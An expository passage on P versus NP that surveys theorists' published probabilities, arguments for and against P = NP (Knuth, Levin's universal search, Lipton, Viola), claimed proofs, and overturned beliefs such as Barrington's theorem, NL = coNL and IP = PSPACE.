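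Lipton and Regan ask whether the same reasoning would once have supported something false. Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work led to the discovery that semidefinite programming (SDP), a broad kind of optimisation, is easy. Without that work, theorists might have noticed that if SDP were easy, one could approximate maximum cut to within a factor of 0.878 while approximating it to within 0.941 stayed NP-hard, and one could count certain matchings in planar networks modulo 7 but not modulo 3 or 5. These would have looked like absurd coincidences, and someone might have taken them as a sign that SDP was hard.

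The parallel is partial because Lipton and Regan's coincidences are odd consequences of a single assumption, while Aaronson's are repeated near-misses between two bodies of work. But they show that theorists are poor judges of which numbers need explaining.

### The fence that failed in 2026

Aaronson extended his argument from approximation to running times, and that part has since turned out to be wrong. His example came from work with Moshkovitz and Russell Impagliazzo on "free games", in which a referee questions two players who can't communicate. They had an algorithm that takes time about N^(log N) to estimate how well the players can do in a game of size N. They could also turn a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a game of size about 2^(√n).

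Together, these two results give an algorithm for 3-SAT. Since log N is about √n, its running time is about 2^(√n × √n), or 2^n, which is no better than trying every setting. If the algorithm for games had taken time N^(log log N), the combination would have solved 3-SAT in roughly 2^(√n log n), which is far faster. Aaronson stressed that the two results had completely different proofs. He thought 3-SAT must need time c^n for some constant c above 1, because otherwise the agreement between them would be "spooky action at a distance".

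OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in less time than that, which refutes Aaronson's conclusion. A coincidence of this kind has therefore led a leading theorist to a false belief, though he was wrong by a small margin. Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm reduces the exponent for a million variables from 1,000,000 to about 970,000, whereas the faster games algorithm would have reduced it to about 10,000. A fence could still exist at a slightly lower running time than Aaronson thought.

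The approximation thresholds do not depend on ETH, and the hardness results behind them remain valid. The refutation weakened the inference that, because the two results never cross, something must be keeping them apart.

### What would follow if P = NP

Another set of arguments concerns the price of believing P = NP. Aaronson listed what would have to be true at the same time:

- Factoring would be in P.
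- Breaking one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, would be no harder than factoring.
- Solving NP-complete problems on average would be no harder than breaking one-way functions.
- Solving them in the worst case would be no harder than solving them on average.
- NP would have polynomial-size circuits.
- NP would equal coNP, so that every "no" answer would have a short proof too.

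Suppose a theorist gives each of these six statements a 30% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 0.07%. But they are far from independent, since P = NP would make all of them true, and their joint probability could be as high as 30%. In 2006, a reader named Douglas objected that each consequence was much less surprising than P = NP itself, so the list added little. Aaronson answered that he meant it as a consistency check. To be consistent, a person can't consider P = NP more likely than its least likely consequence, and the product of the probabilities matters only to the extent that the consequences are independent. The check shows that it is inconsistent to doubt NP = coNP while considering P = NP more likely, but it doesn't show how unlikely NP = coNP is.

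Popular accounts tend to emphasize the practical consequences of P = NP. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), encryption would fail, and protein folding and route planning would become more tractable. Aaronson wrote in 2006 that if P = NP, there would be no special value in creative leaps, and everyone who could follow a proof step by step would be Gauss. These claims assume a fast algorithm. When a commenter named Osias pointed out that many of Aaronson's ten arguments for P ≠ NP were equally consistent with P = NP with a large exponent, Aaronson agreed about four of them, including the one about Gauss.

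AI has also weakened the practical argument that the world would look too strange if P = NP, because some of what P = NP would make possible is now happening without it. If P = NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof, which used to sound too good to be true. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that AI models now find formal proofs of important theorems. Fortnow asks there what P = NP would still make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot do. The models' success does not show that P = NP, because they succeed on problems people care about, while P is defined by the worst case.

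### Do classes differ unless something makes them equal?

Many theorists expect complexity classes to differ by default. Aaronson noted that P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), and PSPACE in EXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of these containments must be strict. If one is strict, he asked, why not all of them? There are infinitely many distinct classes between P and EXP, so he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that two classes are equal.

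The hierarchy theorems, however, compare different amounts of the same resource, while P versus NP compares computing an answer with guessing one that can be checked. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that any problem a machine can solve by guessing can be solved without guessing, using at most the square of the memory. Guessing therefore adds no power when machines are limited to polynomial memory, so the memory versions of P and NP are equal.

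One small result about time points the other way. Lipton and Regan mention a theorem that guessing does help machines limited to linear time. It holds for a standard type of machine with several tapes, but it doesn't carry over if the tapes are replaced by planes or trees. Nobody has been able to extend it even from time n to time n².

Theorists do not apply the default evenly either. Most experts expect P and BPP to be equal because of the link with circuit lower bounds, but they know of no comparable reason for P and NP to be equal. In *NP is Hard*, Fortnow named two pairs of small classes that he thought might turn out equal, including L and NL, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, without and with guessing. The default therefore assumes that theorists can recognise a reason for two classes to be equal before they have a proof. Their record on that between 1986 and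 1994 was mixed, as a later section explains.

### The numbers that theorists have published

Few theorists have put a probability on P ≠ NP in writing. Ryan Williams did so most systematically in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). He put only 80% on P ≠ NP, according to *predicting when pnp is resolved*, a 2019 post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP.

| Who and when | Statement | Probability |
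|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2014 | P ≠ NP | "more like 99%" than 50% |
| Williams, 2018 | P ≠ NP | 80% |
| Williams, 2018 | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | 50% |
| Williams, 2018 | NEXP ≠ coNEXP | 20% |
| Fortnow, 2018 | P ≠ NP | close to 100% |
| Aaronson, before the refutation of ETH | P ≠ NP | 97% |
| Aaronson, after the refutation of ETH | P ≠ NP | 95% |
| Aaronson, 24 November 2026 | P ≠ NP | 96% |

TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates that take majority votes. NC¹ allows only ordinary gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. NEXP is NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time, and in coNEXP the "no" answers, rather than the "yes" answers, have checkable proofs.

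Computer Science Stack Exchange (2019) quotes Williams as calling the exact values "(obviously) nothing too rigorous" and saying that the comparison between problems mattered more. P = NP would imply NEXP = coNEXP, so he had to give NEXP = coNEXP at least the 20% he gave P = NP. He gave it 80%, so he considered likely something that most theorists would count among the unbelievable consequences of P = NP. Since ETH and SETH both imply P ≠ NP, he could not coherently have given either of them more than the 80% he gave P ≠ NP.

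Fortnow thought a 20% chance that P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He found an 80% chance that NEXP = coNEXP even more surprising, because the equality would mean that every easily described tautology has a short proof, for suitable definitions of "easily described" and "short". But he agreed that TC⁰ might equal NC¹, noting that TC⁰ captures constant-depth neural networks, which had turned out to be very powerful.

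According to Fortnow, Williams, like other doubters, argued from past surprises and the shortage of lower bounds. Fortnow replied that doubters pick out the few results that went the unexpected way and ignore the many that didn't, like someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won it. He also wrote that the big surprises all came in the first two decades after 1971, and that in later breakthroughs, such as the polynomial-time test for primes, the proofs were surprising but the theorems were not. That was a fair summary in 2018, but the refutation of ETH was a surprising theorem, even to Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Impagliazzo.

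The gap between Williams's 80% and Aaronson's 97% is large when expressed as odds, which are 4 to 1 and about 32 to 1 in favor of P ≠ NP. To move from 80% to 97%, a theorist would need evidence about eight times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

### How the odds moved after October 2026

Aaronson gave his revised figures on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Asked by the physicist Daniel Harlow whether the news made him more confident in P ≠ NP, he said he had gone from 97% to 95% when ETH was refuted and was now back up to 96%.

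If his estimates were coherent, a fall from 97% to 95% on learning only that ETH is false implies that he had given ETH a 40% chance. If he had given it 90%, the same news would have lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP to 70%. Forty per cent is low for someone who argued in 2014 that 3-SAT should need exponential time. He may have become less confident in ETH since then, and rounding in the 97% and 95% figures alone would allow anything from about 22% to 55%.

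Besides learning that ETH is false, he learned that the algorithm barely beats exponential time, and it is reasonable to find that less alarming than a large saving would have been. Computational Complexity gives another reason for a small revision. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum (picking numbers from a list that add up to a target), because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε above 0, and the new method is much slower than that.

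The percentage point he regained is also a modest update. Moving from 95% to 96% raises the odds from 19:1 to 24:1, which amounts to treating the VP ≠ VNP proofs as about 1.3 times as likely when P ≠ NP as when P = NP. Someone who believed P ≠ NP would already have expected VP ≠ VNP, so its truth was not much news. Computational Complexity adds that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

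Williams seems to have moved toward P = NP. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reports him as saying that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, and reports OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as saying that P probably still does not equal NP. Both remarks come from a summary that Twyman asked the AI model Claude to write, which gives no direct quotation or source for either. Williams's own remarks to AFP were narrower. He said that he felt vindicated and that the result "opens up the possibility of much more efficient ways of computing" in many settings.

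The remark attributed to Williams would be mild for someone with his published numbers, because the failure of ETH lowers confidence in P ≠ NP more when that confidence was lower to begin with. If two theorists both gave ETH 60%, its failure would lower one's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 92.5%, but would lower the other's from Williams's 80% to 50%.

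## Who thinks P might equal NP, and on what grounds?

Williams's 20% for P = NP is high for a complexity theorist, but a few well-known researchers go further and say that P probably equals NP. The most famous is Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*. A larger group votes for P ≠ NP or declines to vote, and complains that the field is too sure of itself.

### Knuth's unknowable algorithm

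In *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*, a 2014 InformIT interview, Knuth said he had come to believe that P = NP, meaning that for some integer M there is an algorithm that solves every n-bit problem in NP in n^M steps. He thinks people will never know M, or even an upper bound on it, because any proof that P = NP will almost surely show that such an algorithm exists without providing one.

He had the same outcome in mind in 2002, when he told Gasarch that the "truly worst case scenario" was a proof that P = NP because there are only finitely many obstructions to it. That wording comes from graph theory. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting points or links, or merging the two ends of a link. Some families of graphs are closed under taking minors, so every minor of a member is also a member. One such family is the planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any links crossing.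 A graph is planar exactly when it has neither of two small graphs as a minor: five points all linked to each other, and two groups of three points in which each point is linked only to the three points in the other group.

Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every family closed under minors has a finite list of forbidden graphs like this. Checking whether a graph contains one of them takes polynomial time, so every such family has a polynomial-time membership test. But the proof doesn't produce the list, and for most families nobody knows it. Knuth said that learning this "tipped the balance" for him.

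He also gave two reasons that he called naive. The first was that so many brilliant people have failed to discover why P ≠ NP, which is weak evidence because the barriers explain the failure. The second was that, if M is finite but enormous, so many algorithms run in n^M steps that it is hard to believe they all fail. The same argument would apply to the hardest problems in EXP, where the time hierarchy theorem shows that all of these algorithms do fail.

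The graph example is a better argument because it weakens the evidence from failed searches. For a theorist who starts out 50% confident that P ≠ NP, failed searches raise that confidence to 91% if they had a 10% chance of missing an existing algorithm, but only to about 53% if the chance was 90%, as it might be for an algorithm that is very hard for people to find.

Knuth's version of P = NP is also compatible with most of Aaronson's "electric fence". Suppose 3-SAT can be solved in time n^M for some gigantic M and no faster. The algorithms and reductions that people discover have small exponents, so they could never combine into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and the problems known to be in P would look just as separate from the NP-hard ones as they do now. The main reason to reject his version is the belief that natural problems don't have gigantic exponents, and he disagrees with most of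 his colleagues about that.

### Levin's universal search

Knuth's distinction between knowing that an algorithm exists and having the algorithm needs one qualification. In 1973 Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, described a single program that finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time if any program does. For 3-SAT it works as follows:

1. List all possible programs, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
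2. Run them all in parallel, giving a program of K bits a 1/2^K share of the time. A ten-bit program gets one step in 1,024. The code ensures that the shares add up to no more than one.
3. Whenever a program outputs a setting of the variables, check whether it satisfies the formula. The time for checking comes out of that program's share.
4. Stop at the first setting that passes, and print it.

Most of these programs are nonsense, but the check catches every wrong output. The search is fast if P = NP, because a fast yes/no algorithm for 3-SAT can also be used to find solutions. We first run the algorithm to check whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, we set the first variable to true and run the algorithm again. If the answer is now "no", we set that variable to false instead. We then do the same for each remaining variable. A formula with 100 variables takes at most 101 runs.

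If P = NP, some program of K bits finds solutions in polynomial time. Levin's search spends one of every 2^K steps running that program, so it takes at most about 2^K times as many steps as the program would alone. The program is fixed, so K does not grow with the formula and the total is still polynomial.

The constant makes the method useless in practice. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits (only 125 bytes) long and takes n² steps on n variables. With 100 variables it needs 10,000 steps, but Levin's search needs up to 2^1000 × 10,000, or about 10^305. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take 10^287 seconds. The same computer could try all 2^100 settings in about 40,000 years, counting one step per setting. Levin's search becomes faster than brute force only at about 1,020 variables, where each needs around 10^307 steps.

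Even a proof that merely shows P = NP, without giving an algorithm, would therefore give us an explicit polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions, namely Levin's search. It would not give us one for recognising formulas that have no solution, because Levin's search runs forever on those, since no output ever passes the check. If we knew K and the running time of the K-bit program, we could stop the search after enough steps and answer "no", but Knuth expects that nobody will learn these numbers.

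Levin's search also means that P ≠ NP is equivalent to one known program taking more than polynomial time on some satisfiable formulas. This doesn't make P ≠ NP easier to prove, because analysing that program means analysing every program it runs.

### Others who have sided with P = NP

The mathematician Béla Bollobás placed himself "on the loony fringe of the mathematical community" when he answered Gasarch's 2002 poll. He thought, "not too strongly", that P = NP and that someone would prove it within twenty years, which no one did. He thought clever geometry and combinatorics might be enough, as they had been when Tim Gowers settled old questions of Stefan Banach's. Bollobás and Charles Read had once believed they had solved the problem, and held a celebratory dinner before they found a fatal mistake.

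Yuri Gurevich of Microsoft also voted for P = NP in that poll. Like Knuth, he expected no practical benefit, because he thought the translations needed to use the algorithm on standard problems would "exert a heavy price".

Richard Lipton, who writes the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP with Ken Regan, has argued for P = NP more often than anyone else in this section, though he has wavered. *A Panel On P vs. NP* reports that when the moderator of a February 2017 panel asked everyone to say what they believed "at gunpoint", only Lipton answered P = NP. A 2018 comment on the blog Computational Complexity, evidently by Regan, mentions that Lipton had since changed his mind. The comment explains that any proof that P = NP must contain a proof of strong circuit lower bounds, and that none of the proposed strategies took this into account.

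A proof that P = NP would also prove a circuit lower bound of the kind that theorists have found so hard. Most functions on n bits need enormous circuits, but it is hard to identify one. If P = NP, we could find one in time polynomial in the length of its table of values, by repeatedly asking whether a given beginning can be extended to a table that no small circuit computes. Some problem in EXP would then need exponentially large circuits.

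By 2020 Regan was describing Lipton's opinion as "fluid". Lipton (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, suggested that people may have guessed the wrong way, since many conjectures were refuted only when someone tried to prove the opposite. He also gave a reason why lower bounds are difficult to prove. Suppose an algorithm must output the string 1011. It could choose a random string, such as 0110, and add it to 1011 bit by bit without carrying, which gives 1101. One part of the algorithm computes 0110 and another computes 1101. Each string alone is random and contains no information about 1011, but adding them at the end gives the answer. A proof that relies on measuring an algorithm's progress towards the answer would therefore find none until the last step.

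Lipton remarked that this trick obstructs only proofs of P ≠ NP, and that this may be a hint that people have guessed wrong. But the trick would obstruct those proofs whether or not P ≠ NP is true, so it explains why a proof is missing but doesn't make P = NP more likely.

Emanuele Viola, a complexity theorist at Northeastern University, is less hesitant. His biographical note in Theory of Computing's *About the Author* says that, "after worrying about it for half his life", he has decided that he believes P = NP. According to *Computational Complexity*, his argument is similar to Williams's and is based on past surprises and the shortage of lower bounds. Fortnow replied, among other things, that nobody had found a non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems such as circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1.

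The October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT is another surprise Viola can cite, but much of Fortnow's point still holds. The algorithm gives no speedup on circuits with many more gates than inputs, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, as it does for the travelling salesman problem.

A commenter on Fortnow's post raised a different objection, that people who promote P = NP should offer another explanation of why some problems seem so much harder than others. Knuth has a partial answer, since gigantic exponents would make problems look hard. Viola's two arguments, as Fortnow reports them, don't explain the difference.

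### Doubt without belief in P = NP

András Salamon named Vardi, Knuth, Lipton and Viola as the visitors who would have changed his answer to the "three sages" question, and Gasarch described them as "serious people who think P=NP". That description overstates the view of Moshe Vardi, a logician at Rice University. He had put non-trivial odds on P = NP when Ron Fagin collected bets, but he told Gasarch in 2002 that this was "essentially a protest vote" and that he had no deep intuition in favour of P = NP.

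Vardi took the main argument for P ≠ NP to be the lack of any fundamental progress beyond exhaustive search, and he thought this argument very weak because people had only begun to explore the space of algorithms. He pointed to algorithms that rest on very deep mathematics, including some for problems about groups that depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. The refutation of ETH, a small advance on exhaustive search, supports his view.

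In his editorial *On P, NP, and Computational Complexity*, Vardi (2010) added that intuition can be a poor guide, citing modern physics as an example. He also asked how much the answer would matter. P could equal NP through an algorithm that takes (10n)^1000 steps, which is 10^2000 steps for a ten-bit input. Or P could differ from NP even though every NP problem can be solved in n^(log log log n) steps. That bound isn't polynomial, but with base-2 logarithms the exponent stays below 3 until n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77, so the algorithm would take fewer than n³ steps on any input that could ever occur.

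Dmytro Taranovsky voted for P ≠ NP in 2019 but saw "substantial uncertainty", because "we fundamentally do not understand computation". He noted that natural classes of problems tend to be comparable, meaning that one contains the other, and that this might hold for complexity classes too. That would contradict theorists' expectation that NP and coNP, for instance, each contain problems that the other lacks.

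Salamon thinks P = NP is false, but he spends one working day in ten on its consequences because P seems "nearly equal to" NP in practice. He means that P also contains very hard problems, not that NP problems are easy. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in P need time n^100 or more, which makes them as hopeless in practice as NP-complete ones.

Charles Rackoff of the University of Toronto took a more unusual position in 2002. He believed that P ≠ NP but that every problem solvable in exponential time (the class EXP) has polynomial-size circuits, which would include every problem in NP. The second belief implies the first, because if P = NP, some problem in EXP needs huge circuits. He aimed to prove P ≠ NP by finding small circuits for hard problems.

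Gasarch counted five respondents in 2002 who said that the field was overconfident about P ≠ NP. The logician Anil Nerode warned that famous mathematicians had failed to solve problems because they expected the wrong answer, even though they had developed all the methods required. He advised researchers to always try both directions.

### Could the axioms leave the question open?

A few people hold that P ≠ NP is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. The statement would still be true or false, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT either exists or doesn't, but no proof from ZFC could establish which.

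The mathematician Francisco Antonio Doria predicted in 2002 that someone would show by 2005 that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor disprove P = NP. In 2003 he and Newton da Costa published a paper that claimed half of this result, that ZFC cannot prove P ≠ NP unless ZFC is inconsistent. *The P-versus-NP page*, a list maintained by the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger, quotes a review by Andreas Blass that found an error in the proof. In the 2019 poll, William Hoza was still optimistic that someone would eventually prove that P ≠ NP is unprovable.

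Others suspect independence because of how NP-complete problems behave. Regan suggested after the 2017 panel that such problems may "masquerade" as members of P, which would explain both why SAT solvers work well in practice and why the two classes are hard to tell apart.

Most theorists give little weight to the idea that the usual axioms can't settle P versus NP, partly because the known methods for showing such things don't seem to apply. Lipton observed that proofs that a combinatorial statement is unprovable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, rely on a function that grows too fast for those axioms to prove it has a value for every input. He saw no way to get such a function from P versus NP, though he said he could easily be wrong.

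Suppose P ≠ NP, and number the programs 1, 2, 3, and so on. Program i fails on a formula of length n if it gives the wrong answer or takes more than n^i steps. Let f(i) be the length of the shortest formula on which program i fails. For f to grow fast enough to make P ≠ NP independent, some programs would have to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time on every formula up to some unimaginable length and fail only on longer ones. P ≠ NP would then be true only because of formulas too long for anyone to write down. Anyone who considers 3-SAT hard at ordinary sizes has a reason to doubt that independence would arise in this way.

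A reader named Geoffrey Irving pointed out that Lipton had answered a narrower question than the one he was asked. P ≠ NP could be unprovable even if nobody can prove that it is unprovable. For some conjectures, a proof that they can't be refuted would show that they are true. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example, because if it were false, a single counterexample would refute it. Regan replied that P versus NP would be simpler if it worked this way. It doesn't, because no finite calculation can confirm that an algorithm is correct and fast on every input.

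In 2002, Stephen Fenner thought that nobody would ever resolve P versus NP, but that it was not independent. A simple statement can have a proof that is too long for anyone to find.

### What 116 claimed proofs tell us

Schneier reported in *P = NP?* (2008) that Woeginger's list of claimed proofs contained 43 papers. The list had 116 entries when Woeginger last revised it in September 2016. By Regan's count, 62 claimed that P = NP, 49 that P ≠ NP, three that the question is unprovable or undecidable, one both answers, and one neither. Experts have accepted none of these proofs.

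Only about one researcher in ten favours P = NP, but 56% of the 111 claimed proofs that take a side are for it. Regan's explanation is that it's easier to imagine having found one algorithm that works than having excluded them all. The balance also shifts from year to year. *Why We Lose Sleep Some Nights* (Lipton, 2012) counted a dozen claims on each side since January 2011. Since P = NP and P ≠ NP can't both be true, at least 49 of the 111 proofs must be wrong. A mistaken proof of either statement is about as likely to appear whether or not P = NP, so mistaken proofs shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds.

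The entries vary a lot. One "proof" that P ≠ NP is evidently a joke by Hubert Chen, who argued that if P = NP, computer scientists could have found the proof quickly, and they haven't. Frank Vega claimed to prove P ≠ NP in 2012, P = NP in 2015 and P ≠ NP again in 2016. Some of the papers appeared in journals or Springer conference proceedings, so publication does not guarantee that a proof is correct. Frederic Gillet posted an algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2013 and added a note a month later explaining why it could not work.

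Many experts have stopped checking claimed proofs. Computational Complexity's *Debunking Proofs* (2009) explains that any paper claiming P ≠ NP should begin by saying how it gets around the known barriers, and that researchers would rather not spend their time arguing with authors. They can work quickly when a claim looks serious. Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP on 6 August 2010, and according to Vardi, hundreds of computer scientists and mathematicians examined it online and had found major gaps by 16 August.

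The first entry on Woeginger's list gives one answer to Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015). In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart claimed to have expressed an NP-hard routing problem as a linear program of polynomial size. Linear programs are easy to solve, so this would have meant that P = NP. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis proved that any symmetric linear program for the travelling salesman problem, the kind Swart used, must be exponentially large. Yannakakis's paper is the only one on the list that *The P-versus-NP page* describes as peer-reviewed, thoroughly verified and generally accepted.

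## Which beliefs about complexity classes were overturned between 1986 and 1994?

Viola and Williams both cite past surprises in arguing that P might equal NP. Three of the best-known came between 1986 and 1990. Contrary to what specialists had expected, theorists proved that programs with only five states can count, that machines with very little memory can confirm that something does not exist, and that a limited computer can check the claims of an untrustworthy but all-powerful one. The last result also discredited a method that theorists had used to decide what to believe.

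### Counting with five states

A branching program is always in one of a fixed number of states, called its width. At each step it reads one bit of its input and moves to a state that depends on the value of that bit. The number of steps is its length, and it may read the same bit many times.

A program with two states can compute parity by switching state whenever it reads a 1. The majority function, which is 1 when at least half of the bits are 1, looks much harder. The obvious program counts the 1s, and if it reads each bit only once, it needs 501 states halfway through a 1,000-bit input, whereas five states can store only a little more than two bits of information.

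In 1983, Borodin, Dolev and colleagues conjectured in *Bounds for Width Two Branching Programs* that for majority "bounded width implies exponential length". They acknowledged that they could prove much less. Chandra, Furst and Lipton had already shown that constant-width programs need more than linear length. The 1983 paper's lower bounds covered only width 2, and they exceeded every polynomial only for programs with a single rejecting state. For other width-2 programs, the lower bound for majority was about n²/log n.

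In *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) proved that programs of width 5 and polynomial length solve exactly the problems in NC¹, which have circuits of logarithmic depth. Majority is in NC¹, so this disproved the 1983 conjecture that bounded-width programs of polynomial length cannot compute it.

Barrington's programs move a token around five positions. Let σ be the move 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let τ be the move 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute "x and y", start the token on position 1 and take four steps:

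1. If x = 1, apply σ.
2. If y = 1, apply τ.
3. If x = 1, undo σ by applying it backwards.
4. If y = 1, undo τ.

If x = 0, steps 1 and 3 do nothing and step 4 cancels step 2, so the token ends on position 1. The same happens if y = 0. If both are 1, the moves don't cancel, because σ followed by τ is not the same as τ followed by σ. The token goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 5, and to 3. Mathematicians call this combination of moves a commutator.

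When x and y are both 1, the four steps together move the token one place along the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. This cycle also passes through all five positions, so after relabelling them we can use the four-step program in place of "if x = 1, apply σ" inside a larger program. Each layer of "and" gates therefore multiplies the length by at most four. "Not" adds no steps, and we can build "or" from "and" and "not". A circuit of depth d becomes a program of at most 4^d steps, so a circuit of depth 3 log₂ n needs at most n⁶ steps, which is polynomial.

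The trick fails with four or fewer positions, because commutators of commutators eventually move nothing. Barrington also proved that polynomial-length programs that only permute three positions cannot compute the "and" of n bits. The small cases that theorists could analyse were therefore misleading. *Barrington Gets Simple* (2009), a post on Lipton's blog, suggests that Barrington succeeded because he considered only groups of permutations, which left him fewer things to try.

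Four specialists had made the conjecture in a single sentence, about a model they said researchers were "just beginning to understand". It is the only one of the three beliefs we can find stated as a conjecture before the proof that overturned it, but there is no sign that the rest of the field was strongly committed to it.

### Confirming that there is no path

The next belief, that NL ≠ coNL, was older and more widespread. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve by guessing with a logarithmic amount of memory. The standard example is deciding whether there is a route from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The machine can easily confirm a "yes" answer by guessing the route link by link, remembering only where it is and how many links it has followed. NL = coNL means that such a machine can also confirm a "no" answer, even though it has to rule out every route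 and can remember the names of only a few points.

S. Y. Kuroda raised the same issue in 1964 when he asked whether the strings outside a context-sensitive language, which is a set of strings generated by a certain kind of grammar, always form another context-sensitive language. This amounts to asking whether guessing machines with memory proportional to the input length can confirm "no" answers. In a 1974 abstract reprinted in Xie's *Complexity, Legacy, and Continuation*, Hartmanis and Harry Hunt stated that the answer to Kuroda's question is "yes" exactly if such a machine can confirm that two regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, match the same strings.

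According to *We All Guessed Wrong* (2009), another post on Lipton's blog, the conventional wisdom was that the answer was "no", because every obvious way of checking that all guesses fail needed far too much memory. *CSE200 Lecture Notes* (Impagliazzo and Gao, 2016) also reports that people had conjectured NL ≠ coNL. Both accounts were written decades after the proof, so they are weaker evidence than a conjecture published beforehand.

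In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that NL = coNL, and that the same holds for any larger amount of memory. Their method, inductive counting, lets an NL machine confirm that there is no route between two points in a network. For example, it can confirm that there is no route from S to T in a network with points S, A, B, C and T and links S→A, A→B and C→T.

Suppose the machine has already computed that exactly three points are reachable from S, counting S itself. It goes through the five points in order, guesses which ones are reachable, and confirms each of those by following a route to it from S. It finds S, A and B, which account for all three reachable points, so T is unreachable. A wrong guess can only make the machine find too few points, and then it stops without an answer, so it never falsely concludes that T is unreachable.

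The machine still has to learn that the number is three. It does this by counting the points within 0 links of S, then within 1, 2 and so on:

- **Within 0 links** there is only S, so the count is 1.
- **Within 1 link**, the machine checks each of the five points to see whether it is S or has a link from S. Only S and A pass, so the count is 2.
- **Within 2 links**, for each of the five points, the machine again finds the two points within 1 link by guessing and walking. It then checks whether the point is one of them or has a link from one of them. S, A and B pass. For C, the machine finds S and A, and neither is C or links to C. Since it knows there are only two points within 1 link, it can't have missed one, so C fails. T fails for the same reason. The count is 3.
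- **Within 3 links**, the machine finds S, A and B, and none of them links to C or T. The count is still 3, so going further will add nothing.

After each stage the machine stores only the number of points it found, not which ones they were. Marking every reachable point in a network of a million points could take a million bits, but a count or the name of a point takes only 20. The method needs about eight such numbers at once, or 160 bits. This is consistent with Immerman's estimate in *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complementation* that the construction multiplies the machine's memory by about eight.

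Immerman's paper also shows that the old belief was already weakening. Earlier in 1987, Lange, Jenner and Kirsig had proved that a hierarchy of classes built on logarithmic memory collapses to its second level, and others soon extended their result. These collapses, together with his own work in logic, led Immerman to expect that NL = coNL. His work in logic had already produced a theorem about complements that many people had thought false.

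Accounts differ on how Szelepcsényi, a student in Bratislava, came to work on the problem. In the legend, he missed a class and solved the famous problem because he thought it was homework. *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complement*, a set of course notes, says he took it from a list of starred problems. According to a reader of *We All Guessed Wrong*, Szelepcsényi's thesis adviser, Branislav Rovan, said he had shown Szelepcsényi a table of known results with one blank entry and warned him not to spend time on it.

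The post adds that the proof uses nothing unknown in the 1960s, and that hardly anyone had worked on the problem. The 23 years without a solution were therefore weak evidence that Kuroda's question was hard, and even weaker evidence that its answer was "no".

NL = coNL is a reason not to treat NP ≠ coNP as obvious, since the same intuition suggests that both equalities are false. But the proof's method, inductive counting, does not carry over to NP, because it visits every configuration the machine could reach, and a polynomial-time machine can reach exponentially many.

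### Checking an untrustworthy prover

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, which has unlimited computing power but may lie, and a verifier, which runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. A problem is in the class IP if some verifier accepts with probability more than 2/3 when the answer is "yes" and the prover does its best, and with probability less than 1/3 when the answer is "no", whatever the prover does.

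Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, illustrate this with two networks that the prover claims differ in more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. The prover can always tell if the networks really differ. Otherwise, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and the prover has only about a one in a million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row.

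IP contains NP, because the prover can send an ordinary proof, and theorists knew that IP is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Babai, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, recalled in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) that IP had looked much smaller than PSPACE. He had thought it plausible that IP did not even contain coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

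He had two reasons. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had proved that if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. That left open whether longer conversations would help, but Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser then constructed an oracle relative to which coNP is not contained in IP. Chang and colleagues write that this led people to believe, for a while, that coNP is not contained in IP without the oracle either. Babai called such results an "emotional barrier" and thought it had taken considerable courage to look for an interactive proof for a harder problem.

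On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that several provers, questioned separately by the verifier, could prove the value of the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant but apparently much harder to compute. Relative to the Fortnow–Sipser oracle, even several provers cannot handle all of coNP, so his proof had to use a method that fails relative to some oracles. On 13 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow (who had helped build that oracle), Howard Karloff and Nisan announced that a single prover was enough, which put the whole polynomial hierarchy inside IP. Adi Shamir announced IP = PSPACE on 26 December, so the belief was overturned in 29 days.

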